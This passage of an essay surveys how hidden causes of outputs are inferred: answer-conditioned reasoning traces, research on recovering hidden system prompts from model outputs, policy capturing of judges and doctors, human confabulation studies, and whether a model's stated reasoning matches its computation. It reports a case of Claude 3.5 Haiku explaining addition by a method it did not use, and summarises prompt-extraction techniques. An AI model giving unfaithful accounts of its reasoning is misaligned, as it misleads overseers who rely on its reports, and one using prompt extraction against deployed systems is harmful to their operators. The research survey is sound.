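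H(next token | Q, R₍<t₎) − H(next token | Q, A, R₍<t₎)

over the whole trace. A large value means that the answer is steering the writing at each step. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the trace, but this value rose. Their explanation is that a model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it, much as people who try not to think of something keep thinking of it. A reconstruction that hides its use of the answer may therefore depend on it more heavily.

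Training a model on reasoning reconstructed from a known answer can harm its performance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had a model solve 935 problems twice, once from the question alone and once with the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that led to it. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and trained a copy of the model on each set. On the 500 problems in MATH-500, the copy trained on solutions written from the question alone scored 95.1%, and the other scored 78.9%. Because every solution in both sets had a correct final answer, checking the answers could not have shown which set would produce the weaker model.

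Most of the damage came from the instruction. When the model saw the answer but received neutral instructions, the loss was only about one point. Lee and colleagues think the harmful solutions taught the copy to justify a known answer instead of searching for an unknown one. This result is in tension with the idea that students benefit from solutions without dead ends. The difference may be due to the students. This one was already a strong reasoning model, scoring 95.2% before any further training, whereas those in the R1 experiment were ordinary chat models that could gain from almost any orderly derivation.

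### Recovering a hidden prompt

Other hidden causes of an output are easier to infer. One is the system prompt, hidden text that many companies add to whatever their users type into a language model. Researchers have had some success in reconstructing system prompts from a model's outputs.

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) describes a system that reconstructs each hidden prompt to Llama-2 Chat from 64 ordinary outputs. The system reproduced 21.1% of the prompts exactly and achieved a word-overlap F1 of 79.5. One prompt asked which of solar energy, wind energy and coal is a nonrenewable resource. The three sample outputs all name coal and define nonrenewable resources, and one mentions "the options given", so the gist of the question is easy to guess. The exact prompt is harder to recover because none of these outputs mentions solar or wind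 energy.

Later methods need less output. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) recovered 10.4% of users' prompts exactly from a single output, with an F1 of 65.9. Even with eight outputs each, they recovered only 0.4% of system prompts exactly, which tend to be longer and more complex. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) report an exact-match score of 64.8% from single responses by a small Qwen model, for prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens, and 17% for a Llama model. The 64.8% figure is doubtful because the reported F1 score is only 63.6. Identical prompts overlap completely, so F1 should be at least as high as the share of exact matches.

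Prompts are easier to recover than reasoning traces partly because they are short. R1's average trace is about 200 times as long as the prompts in that last experiment, and an answer cannot provide more information about the trace than the answer itself contains. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, found that input length and vocabulary size affect the difficulty of recovery more than model size does. They recovered inputs of up to 17 tokens without false positives, but they used the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens, and they note that no method works reliably from text alone. These scores contain far more information about the input than the text does. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved recovery by 5 to 27 points when they gave their system next-token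 probabilities from 32 steps instead of 16.

A prompt also leaves more evidence in the output than a reasoning trace does. It sets the topic and often the format, and responses tend to repeat its words. An abandoned attempt in a reasoning trace may not show in the answer, as when R1 tries a substitution and drops it.

Researchers can also check a guessed prompt by giving it to the model and comparing the new response with the old one. A match shows that the prompt could have produced the response, but not that it did. Ye and colleagues point out, for example, that "3-1" and "1+1" both yield "2". The equivalent check for a reasoning trace is to insert a guessed trace into an open model and see whether the same answer follows. This check is much weaker, because any sound derivation should pass.

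Finally, a hidden prompt stays the same across outputs, so each of the 64 outputs in the 2024 experiment added evidence about the same text, and recovery improved with more outputs. But a reasoning model writes a new trace on each run, so asking the question again produces an answer that follows a different trace.

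## Attempts to infer how experts decide from their decisions

A doctor who has assessed hundreds of patients probably assessed most of them in a similar way. These habits are roughly as stable as a hidden prompt, so each decision adds evidence about them. Psychologists use records of an expert's decisions to work out which information the expert relies on, a method called policy capturing or judgement analysis. Much of it goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, according to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018).

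### From decisions to weights

Researchers first list the information in each case as a set of numbers, which they call cues. They then record the expert's decision or rating for each case, fit a statistical model that predicts the decisions from the cues, and read off the weight that each cue receives. The usual model is a weighted sum,

J = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ

where J is the judgement, the Xs are the cues and the bs are the weights. Software chooses the weights that make the squared errors of the predictions as small as possible.

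Suppose a loan officer rates four applicants out of 10.

| Applicant | Steady job (1 = yes) | Missed payments | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The formula J = 6 + 3 × (steady job) − 2 × (missed payments) reproduces all four ratings. A steady job adds three points and each missed payment subtracts two, but missed payments matter more here because going from none to two lowers the rating by four points. To compare cues fairly, researchers measure each cue and the ratings in standard deviations. The weights then become 0.6 for the job and −0.8 for missed payments. Dividing the size of each weight by the sum of the two sizes gives 43% for the job and 57% for missed payments. Another convention, which Paul Hoffman proposed in 1960, gives 36% and 64%.

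These percentages describe how the officer rated these four people. If none of them had missed a payment, her ratings could not show how much she minds missed payments. Real ratings never fit a formula so neatly, and a formula with many weights can fit chance patterns in the sample, so careful researchers test it on cases they did not use to fit it.

### Hoffman's warning

Hoffman, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, was an early user of the method. His paper *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) analysed the judgements of two people who had each rated the intelligence of 100 others from profiles containing nine items of information. For one of them, a weighted sum of the items had a correlation of 0.95 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect. When the same person rated the same profiles again several days later, the correlation between the two sets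 of ratings was only 0.88.

Yet Hoffman warned that even perfect predictions would not prove that a model described the expert's mental process. For positive numbers, X + Y equals √(X² + 2XY + Y²), so judgements that fit one formula fit the other equally well. He called such models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so the chemical formula alone is not enough to identify which mineral a sample is.

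This did not trouble Hoffman. He thought a model that predicts well is enough for science, and need not resemble anything inside the judge. Such a model is enough for forecasting an expert's decisions, but not for explaining them to a defendant or patient.

Hoffman's two formulas agree exactly, like the two lamp chips. Rules that agree only roughly can be just as hard to tell apart in practice. Rorer, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, a revised version of a 1971 conference paper, described a computer that rated imaginary applicants to medical school by 11 known rules. His team then analysed the ratings as if they did not know the rules. Each applicant had three scores from 0 to 3, and one of the rules multiplied two of them, x and y. The weighted sum that comes closest to this rule is

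1.5x + 1.5y − 2.25

An applicant with scores of 3 and 3 gets 9 from the real rule and 6.75 from the weighted sum. One with scores of 3 and 0 gets 0 from the rule and 2.25 from the sum. Across all possible applicants, the two sets of results still have a correlation of 0.88, and a researcher who saw this might well conclude that the computer was adding. Weighted sums matched most of the other rules even more closely, but not those that consult one score at a time.

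The rules gave different results mainly for applicants with mixed scores. If someone is outstanding on two measures and very weak on the third, a committee that judges people by their weakest point will reject them, while one that counts strengths may admit them. Nearly all the rules lead to the same decision when an applicant is uniformly strong or uniformly weak, so even a long record of such applicants reveals little about which rule a committee uses.

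### Bail decisions in two London courts

When an English court adjourns a case, the magistrates must decide whether to release the defendant unconditionally, release them with conditions or keep them in custody. Mandeep Dhami studied 342 of these decisions in two London courts for *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003). She recorded 25 possible cues, such as the defendant's age and previous offences, classified each decision as punitive or not, and then compared two rules.

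The first rule adds up the weights of all 25 cues and predicts a punitive decision if the total reaches a threshold. One cue can therefore offset another, as when a clean record offsets a serious charge.

The second rule, the matching heuristic, checks one cue at a time. Each cue has a "critical value" that points towards punishment, and the rule ranks the cues by how often the court was punitive when that value was present. Starting from the top, it predicts a punitive decision at the first critical value and ignores the remaining cues. If none of the first k cues has its critical value, it predicts leniency. Dhami chose the k that worked best on the cases used for fitting, which was about three.

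On new cases, the matching heuristic correctly predicted 91.8% of decisions in one court, against 86.3% for the weighing rule. In the other court, the figures were 85.4% and 73.4%. Always guessing the more common decision would have been right a little more than half the time in either court.

The simple rule was disturbing less for its accuracy than for relying on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided or requested. Dhami described the courts as "passing the buck", and found that those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. If the courts did follow them, a defendant who seemed to get a fresh hearing was mostly having an earlier decision repeated.

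The record does not quite prove this. The police, the prosecutor and the magistrates may all have responded to something Dhami did not record, in which case their decisions would agree even if none of them copied the others. A researcher could test this by giving magistrates case files that are identical except for what the prosecution requests.

The charge that courts pass the buck does not depend on which rule describes how they decide. A court that adds up weighted cues but gives nearly all the weight to earlier decisions is passing the buck as much as one that checks those decisions one by one. Policy capturing is more likely to show which cues go with a decision than how the expert combines them.

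### Was the comparison fair?

Critics objected that the simple rule had an advantage because the number of cues it used could be adjusted, while the weighing rule had to use all 25. Bröder (2002), in *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, had already applied the procedure from an earlier study by Dhami and Peter Ayton to simulated data and found that its conclusions were not valid.

Ganzach and Givon (2010), in *On Assessing the Predictive Validity of Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, simulated a court much like Dhami's. It had 25 cues, but its decisions depended on a weighted sum of three of them, plus random error. Although the court weighed its evidence by design, the matching heuristic predicted new decisions better than Dhami's weighing rule did in all eight versions of the simulation.

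This happens because the weighing rule sets each cue's weight to the share of punitive decisions among cases with that cue's critical value. In a court that is punitive half the time, a cue that the court ignores still gets a weight of about 0.5, while a very informative cue might get 0.8. Twenty-two ignored cues can easily outweigh three that matter. The matching heuristic can leave out the ignored cues by stopping early.

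In the four simulations where half the decisions were punitive, roughly as in Dhami's courts, the heuristic's false advantage was between 1 and 9 percentage points. Dhami found advantages of 5.5 and 12 points, so the flaw could account for the whole gap in one court and much of it in the other. The simulations do not show that it did, and Ganzach and Givon say explicitly that people may still use such heuristics.

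### Two traffic judges

Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, repeated the comparison with 639 case files from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town. They tried several versions of each rule because seemingly technical details turned out to matter.

One such detail is the choice of critical value. Suppose that a court punishes 300 of 400 men severely and 90 of 100 women. Dhami's version of the heuristic would use "man" as the critical value, because more men than women received severe sentences. An alternative version would use "woman", because the rate is higher for women (90% against 75%). Dhami's version did significantly worse than a well-constructed weighing rule. The alternative did only slightly worse than the weighing rule, and the difference was not statistically significant. Allowing the number of cues in the weighing rule to vary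 did not improve its predictions, so the extra adjustable number made little difference in these courts.

The two rules describe very different ways of thinking. The heuristic used fewer than two cues on average, while the versions of the weighing rule that allowed cue selection used between six and nine. A judge who considers only one fact could therefore have left much the same record of decisions as a judge who weighs eight.

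But neither rule predicted the sentences well. Leiser and Schatzberg divided sentences into severe and lenient at the midpoint, so guessing would be right half the time, and the versions of the heuristic were right only about 60% of the time on average. The models left out some information in the files, including the defence pleas and the defendants' economic status. The researchers also had to combine fines, licence suspensions and prison terms into one measure of severity without knowing how the judges weighed them against each other. Since the two models tied and both predicted poorly, the judges could easily have used a third process that nobody tested.

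The files did show a difference between the judges. Judge A gave severe sentences to 89% of Arab defendants who did not appear in court. The figure was 45% to 49% for Arab defendants who appeared and for Jewish defendants whether they appeared or not. Judge B showed no sign of treating any combination of ethnicity and attendance differently. Local lawyers had already told the researchers informally that the judges differed. The 89% comes from only about 28 cases, and those defendants may have had something else in common, but a pattern like this gives an appeal court or a journalist a specific question to ask.

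Leiser and Schatzberg wanted to compare their models with the judges' own accounts of how they decided. Both judges declined to discuss it.

### Differences between doctors

Researchers have more control when they write the cases themselves. For *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018) sent 28 Irish general practitioners a booklet about "James", a 45-year-old man with chronic back pain. His history was the same in all 34 versions of the case, but his current scores for mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and pain varied. The doctors rated how severe his case was and how likely he was to become disabled.

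Nothing else about James changed, so a doctor could not have been responding to an unrecorded fact about him. Weighted sums accounted for about 80% of the variation in a typical doctor's severity ratings. The weights differed enormously between doctors, as the figures for three of the 28 show (in per cent, rounded).

| Doctor | Mobility | Self-esteem | Sleep | Motivation | Present pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
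| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Second | 90 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 23 | 66 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

A patient in great pain who can still move well would probably seem a severe case to the first doctor and a mild one to the second. Neither would necessarily know that a colleague judges so differently. The weights also depended on the question. Half the doctors gave present pain the most weight when judging severity, but motivation was most often the top cue when they judged future disability. With only 34 cases per doctor, the individual weights are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 3 to 98.

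Dwyer and colleagues could not say which doctor was right, because nobody has established the correct weights for such cases. Where researchers know what happened to the patients, they can fit a second model that predicts the outcome from the same cues and compare its weights with the expert's. Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, did this with 34 experienced nurses and 63 students. The participants judged whether patients in 25 scenarios drawn from real records were at risk of sudden deterioration. A patient counted as at risk if the records showed that they had died, needed resuscitation or gone into intensive care.

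On paper cases, temperature had a typical weight of 0.149 in the participants' judgements, compared with 0.052 in the model of real outcomes. The participants underweighted consciousness (0.245 against 0.301) and breathing rate (0.275 against 0.320). Yang and Thompson suggest that showing nurses the model's weights could improve their judgement.

The finding about temperature is less secure than it looks because Yang and Thompson calculated each weight from the simple correlation between a cue and the judgements. If feverish patients also tend to have a fast pulse, a nurse who looks only at the pulse will seem to be using temperature too. In a separate analysis of all the participants together, adding temperature to heart rate, breathing rate and consciousness did not help predict their judgements on paper cases. Individual nurses may still have relied on temperature, but a trainer should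 check this by changing only the temperature in a case before telling them to stop using it.

### Stated weights and captured weights

Hoffman also asked his raters to divide 100 points among the items of information according to how important each had been. He then compared these stated weights with the ones he had inferred from their ratings. The two sets agreed closely for one of the two people who rated intelligence but differed for the other, especially on three of the nine items. Oddly, the second person was the one whose ratings the weighted sum had predicted almost perfectly.

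A third case involved a psychologist who judged how sociable people were from eight personality scores. He said he looked for overall patterns, and that certain pairs of scores mattered only when both were extreme. Hoffman built a model that followed this description, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the psychologist's judgements. A plain weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91. Judging by the model, the psychologist had also overstated the importance of the pairs. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he admitted that one person was too few to support that conclusion.

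Rorer's simulations suggest that the psychologist's description may have been accurate. A weighted sum can closely imitate a rule that uses patterns, so its success does not show that the psychologist ignored them. Hoffman may also have translated the description into the wrong formula. When the weights an expert reports differ from those a model infers from the expert's decisions, either the expert or the model may be wrong.

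The same caution applies to *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001), the doctoral thesis that preceded Dhami's study of the London courts. Cues outside the law on bail best predicted some magistrates' decisions, but those magistrates did not report the cues as influential. They may not have known that the cues influenced them, or they may have been reluctant to admit it. The matching heuristic, which attributes each decision to a single cue, may also have identified the wrong one.

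Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid assuming that everyone decides in the same way. In the five studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people chose between options with several features, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers identified which of a range of strategies best fitted each person's choices and compared it with the person's report. They concluded that people often know how they made such choices. The reports were also more accurate than the guesses of informed observers, which suggests that people were not simply inferring their reasons as an observer would. But choosing a home for oneself depends on one's own preferences, and a magistrate or nurse who applies professional standards to a stranger's case may have less insight, or more reason to give the approved answer.

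## What experts can and cannot say about their own judgement

A researcher can ask an expert how she made her decisions instead of working backwards from them. Suppose the family doctor asks the dermatologist why she called the mole malignant. She may describe its border and colour but forget to mention that she also compared it with the moles around it, which she does out of habit. She may say that it looked wrong and that she cannot tell why. Or she may sincerely say that the border convinced her, when the covering letter about the patient's mother had already done so. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own reasons confabulation, and language models also give false reasons for their answers. An incomplete account can still be useful, and an expert who admits that she does not know has at least warned the listener. Confabulation is harder to deal with because the answer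 would sound sensible to the family doctor.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote that there are things we know but cannot tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and she may even have an entirely wrong idea of how she does it. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave the rule. A rider who is tipping to one side must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r that follows

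r ∝ v² / a

where v is the speed and a is the angle of tilt. At twice the speed, the radius should be four times as large. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this, and most people who ride perfectly well have never heard of it.

Polanyi's definition of tacit knowledge distinguishes attending to something from relying on it. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face as a whole and relies on its features. Their knowledge of the features is tacit to the extent that they cannot say which ones they are relying on. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis works the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students have to learn to recognise them at the bedside. Students also struggle for weeks before they can make out the shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Teachers pass on the skill by showing examples until students discover what the teachers could not put into words.

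Tacit knowledge can sometimes become explicit. Polanyi accepted that researchers can identify some of a skilled person's movements by studying them, and that this can help in training. But he also thought that attending to the parts of a skill interferes with it, so a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to play.

It is easy to overestimate how much people know but cannot say. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, discuss an experiment in which people sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, participants put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but stated a suitable rule on only 48.4% of the trials. They seemed to know much more than they could tell. But anyone who guesses between two piles is right half the time. If participants knew the answer on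 a share k of the trials and guessed on the rest, their success rate would be

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718

which gives k = 0.436. They knew the answer on about 44% of the trials, slightly fewer than the number on which they stated a suitable rule, so the experiment gives no sign of hidden knowledge.

### What surgeons leave out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed the teaching and compared the transcripts with a full list of steps, which three more surgeons helped compile.

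| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts therefore left out about 28 of the 46 steps on average. They explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time.

The researchers then interviewed the same three experts. When they described the operation freely, the experts mentioned an average of 20 of the 46 steps, or 44%. An interviewer then used cognitive task analysis, a structured way of questioning people about each stage of a task, and the average rose to 31 steps, or 66%.

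An expert who recalls a step under questioning could put it into words all along, so much of what the surgeons left out was not tacit in Polanyi's sense. The 15 steps still missing are better candidates for tacit knowledge, though some may be steps that a particular surgeon does not take, since good surgeons can differ. The percentages are also rough. The 73% for decisions represents 11 omissions out of a possible 15, and transcripts record only speech, so anything a surgeon demonstrated in silence would presumably have counted as left out. But the list itself came from interviews with surgeons, so it would not include a step that none of them could describe.

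The result fits other research on medical teaching. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a 2019 review, reports that experts typically fail to describe about 70% of the critical decisions in a procedure when they explain it to novices. It also reports that trainees learn more from teaching based on cognitive task analysis. That makes the extra steps valuable, but a surgeon who answers detailed questions may partly be describing how the operation should go.

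### Four identical pairs of stockings

Experts who leave things out when they explain a judgement may still be right about what they mention. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known evidence that people can be wrong about that too. Its title reverses a phrase from Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell".

In one of their experiments, 52 passersby examined a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which pair was the best quality and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

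Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by unknowingly working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they decided. People might therefore say they preferred a pair of stockings for its finer knit rather than its place on the table, because its place does not seem a plausible reason.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position correlated with the choices but may not have caused them. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right, comparing each with the one before. If they tended to favour whichever they saw last, the order of viewing was the cause, and they were right to deny that position mattered. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that people might be "shopping around" and holding off on the early items. An experimenter could test this explanation by asking half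 the shoppers to start from the right. But a shopper who credited the knit would be mistaken either way, since the knit did not differ. Sher and Winkielman (2014), in a commentary on Newell and Shanks's article, accept that poor measures of awareness have weakened research on unconscious influences, but think the article understates the evidence for such influences.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a paper in *Philosophy*, defends the shoppers in another way. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. It adds that sceptics treat what people work out or remember afterwards as if it were introspection. On this view, a shopper could be fully aware of comparing the stockings and settling on one without knowing what inclined her towards it. This may well rescue introspection, but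 it would not help an applicant who wants to know what caused a loan officer to turn him down, because an officer who is aware only of having weighed up his file cannot tell him.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may also have known that position had influenced them and denied it to avoid looking silly. Those shoppers would have been lying, or at least evading the question, rather than confabulating.

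### Who was influenced?

In another of the 1977 experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. For example, the researchers expected students who had learned "ocean–moon" to think of the brand Tide when asked to name a detergent. On average, learning the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected word, from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, students hardly ever mentioned the pairs and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

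These explanations may be more accurate than they seem. If 100 students learn the pair, about 20 will give the expected word, but about ten of them would have given it without learning the pair. Those ten may be right to cite their mothers. We cannot tell from the experiment which ten they are, because it shows only that one group gave the word more often than another. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their participants may often have been right that something else influenced them more.

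When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. For each expected word, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. This ratio ranged from 0% to 244%. A ratio of 0% suggests that people were unaware of the influence, but even 100% would not show that the students who reported an influence were the ones who had been influenced.

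Ericsson and Simon make a related objection. People who took part under one condition cannot remember why they behaved differently from people in another, because they never made that comparison while doing the task. They can only work out an answer, as an outsider would. A loan officer faces the same difficulty when someone asks why she is stricter than the officer at the next desk. Ericsson and Simon add that Smith and Miller, in a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, generally agree with their critique.

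The 1977 experiments are also weak evidence of how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to misjudge what had influenced them. They add that they were bad at finding such situations, and that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

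*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes a way to obtain explanations that are suspect from the start. Participants look at photographs of two women's faces and choose the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes asks them to explain their choice while they look at the chosen photograph. In some of these cases, the experimenter has used a card trick to swap the photographs, so participants are actually looking at the face they rejected.

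In the first study, from 2005, participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. In a second study, 80 people each judged 15 pairs of faces, with four seconds per pair and three swaps per person. They noticed 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

Participants who had not noticed the swap explained choices they had not made. One said, "I like big eyes", and another said the woman looked kind and resembled a good friend. The researchers had expected such explanations to be less emotional, less detailed and less certain than explanations of real choices. In the 2005 study, independent raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in any of these respects. Johansson and colleagues then used word counts and software that measures similarity of meaning to compare 163 explanations given after undetected swaps with 228 ordinary ones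 from the second study. They found very few differences.

A listener therefore has little chance of recognising confabulation by how it sounds. The experiment does not show that people also make up their reasons for real choices, because someone can describe a memory and an invention in the same words. Some of the explanations may have been partly true. A person who likes big eyes may have chosen the first face for its eyes and then found that the second face had big eyes too.

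### Psychologists and stockbrokers

Most of the shoppers, the students and the people choosing faces were not experts judging in their own field. They had little at stake and no training in the task. A radiologist might well notice if someone swapped the scan she had just assessed, because she would have studied it for longer and looked for particular things.

Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies of professionals, in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality-test scores and stockbrokers assessed shares from figures such as earnings ratios. The participants said how much they had relied on each item, and researchers compared their answers with weights inferred from their judgements by policy capturing. Every study that allowed this comparison found serious discrepancies, but almost all also found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson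 call this agreement a "lonely outcropping of accuracy", since they had found hardly any other evidence that people can report what influenced them.

Psychologists learn in training that a high score on the schizophrenia scale suggests severe illness, so they can name that score as a reason for their judgement without observing their own thinking. They could probably have said how much weight they give each score before they saw any patients.

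Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea with people who read a woman's long application for a job as a crisis-centre counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether she had excellent academic qualifications and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Outsiders, who had not read the application, predicted how such details would affect their own judgement. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

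| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were accurate about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows that qualifications should count and spilled coffee should not. They were very inaccurate about what influenced their other ratings. The outsiders were about as accurate as the participants in every case, which suggests that both groups relied on the same common beliefs.

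Each of these correlations rests on only five details, so the exact figures are imprecise. They also compare averages. If one participant dislikes clumsy people and another finds clumsiness endearing, and both know it, their reports will cancel out along with the real effects, and the averages won't show that either of them knew. Morris and colleagues looked at each person's choices separately and found that people knew more about their own choices than informed observers did.

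Nisbett and Wilson proposed a similar test for professionals, such as asking a stockbroker for a colleague's weights as well as his own. If the weights he gives for his colleague predict his own decisions as well as those he reports for himself, he is probably just reciting what stockbrokers learn. The Irish general practitioners studied by Dwyer and colleagues would suit this test because their weights differed so much that a doctor who reported his own correctly could hardly have got them from a shared textbook.

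A doctor who explains a decision from training rather than from memory will describe the approved method even when they departed from it, so the explanation will be wrong in just the cases that a patient or a court has most reason to investigate. When the explanation is accurate, a patient may not care which source it came from.

### Talking while working

Herbert Simon, who had studied people thinking aloud as they solved puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, thought such reports had some value. He and Ericsson argued that people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in their short-term memory at that moment. Reports go wrong when someone asks for information that was never in short-term memory or is no longer there, and people infer an answer instead of remembering one.

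According to this theory, the effect of thinking aloud depends on the instructions. People who are asked only to say their thoughts do little extra work, apart from finding words for anything they were picturing. But if they must also explain or justify each step, they have to look for information they would not otherwise have considered, and this can change how they do the task. Polanyi's pianist would presumably have the same trouble if a teacher asked him to explain each finger movement.

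In simple tasks, what people say as they work closely matches what they do. Other researchers reanalysed the card-sorting experiment and found that participants had put the card where they said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But sorting cards by a stated rule is much simpler than diagnosing cancer, and a person who announces a move has an obvious reason to make it.

Even accurate reports can be incomplete. In another experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people learned to sort items and wrote down their rules, typically in about eight words. A week later, they sorted the items again from their own descriptions. Strangers also sorted the items, using only those descriptions. All the results were fairly similar, but people's second sorting matched the strangers' sorting better than it matched their own first attempt. They had evidently used something the first time that they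 did not write down.

Practice makes it harder for people to report how they reached an answer. In a study of people who memorised lists of word pairs, many said they had used a linking word from an earlier list to remember a new pair. Those who went through the list ten more times after learning it were less likely to report such links. They seem to have begun recalling the answers directly, which left no intermediate step to report. Experts, who have practised for years, may have the same difficulty. For example, a learner driver can often describe a gear change in more detail than someone who has driven for decades.

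Ericsson and Simon believed they could explain most of the failures in Nisbett and Wilson's review. They argued that the questions were often asked too late, were too general, or were about how people would have reacted in different circumstances, which nobody can remember because it did not happen. The objection about timing is doubtful, because Nisbett and Wilson say that researchers usually asked their questions immediately, often within seconds, and the shoppers had to give their reasons as soon as they had chosen. The objection about the kind of question is more convincing, because people are more likely to theorise when asked "Why did you choose that pair?" than when asked "What are you thinking now?"

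*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while making decisions generally revealed more of the steps than people who reported afterwards. In *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research*, thinking aloud affected how long people took, but not what information they looked up or how accurate their judgements were.

### What to ask the dermatologist

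The family doctor would therefore learn more by listening to the dermatologist talk through the next photograph than by asking her a month later why she made this diagnosis. By then she may have forgotten the covering letter, and Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time. If she says while looking at a mole that its border is uneven, she has almost certainly noticed the border, but she may also have used the colour without mentioning it.

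Her commentary will be most informative when the case is difficult and she works through several possibilities. If she recognises a melanoma at a glance, she may have nothing to report between seeing the picture and knowing the answer, and if pressed for a reason, she may give one that is plausible but not the real one.

She also cannot tell from memory whether she would have made the same diagnosis without the covering letter. She can predict this, but a colleague's prediction might be just as good. The family doctor could get better evidence by sending similar photographs to several dermatologists, with the letter attached to half of the photographs.

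## Whether an AI system's stated reasoning is the reasoning it used

The test with the covering letter is easier to run on a language model than on dermatologists. Researchers can give the same model the same case twice, with and without the letter, and the model has no memory of the first attempt. They can then find the cases where the letter changed the answer and check whether the model mentioned the letter.

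A model's stated reasoning may be a reasoning trace written before the answer or an explanation that someone requested afterwards. Only the trace can influence the answer, because the answer already exists when the model writes the explanation. The explanation may still be true, but the model produces it like any other text, as a likely continuation of the conversation.

### How a model added 36 and 59

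*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, recounts a case in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's later explanation with its computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced which internal activity contributed to its answer. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked only with the last digits, using a stored fact, much like an entry in a memorised addition table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

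When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This justifies the answer, since anyone who follows the steps will get 95. It is also partly faithful to what the model did, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But it leaves out the rough estimate that the model used instead of carrying.

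The mismatch is less surprising given how models learn. Training adjusted the network's weights until it added correctly, and also taught it to imitate texts in which people explain addition. Neither process required the network's explanation to match its calculation.

### Planting a hint

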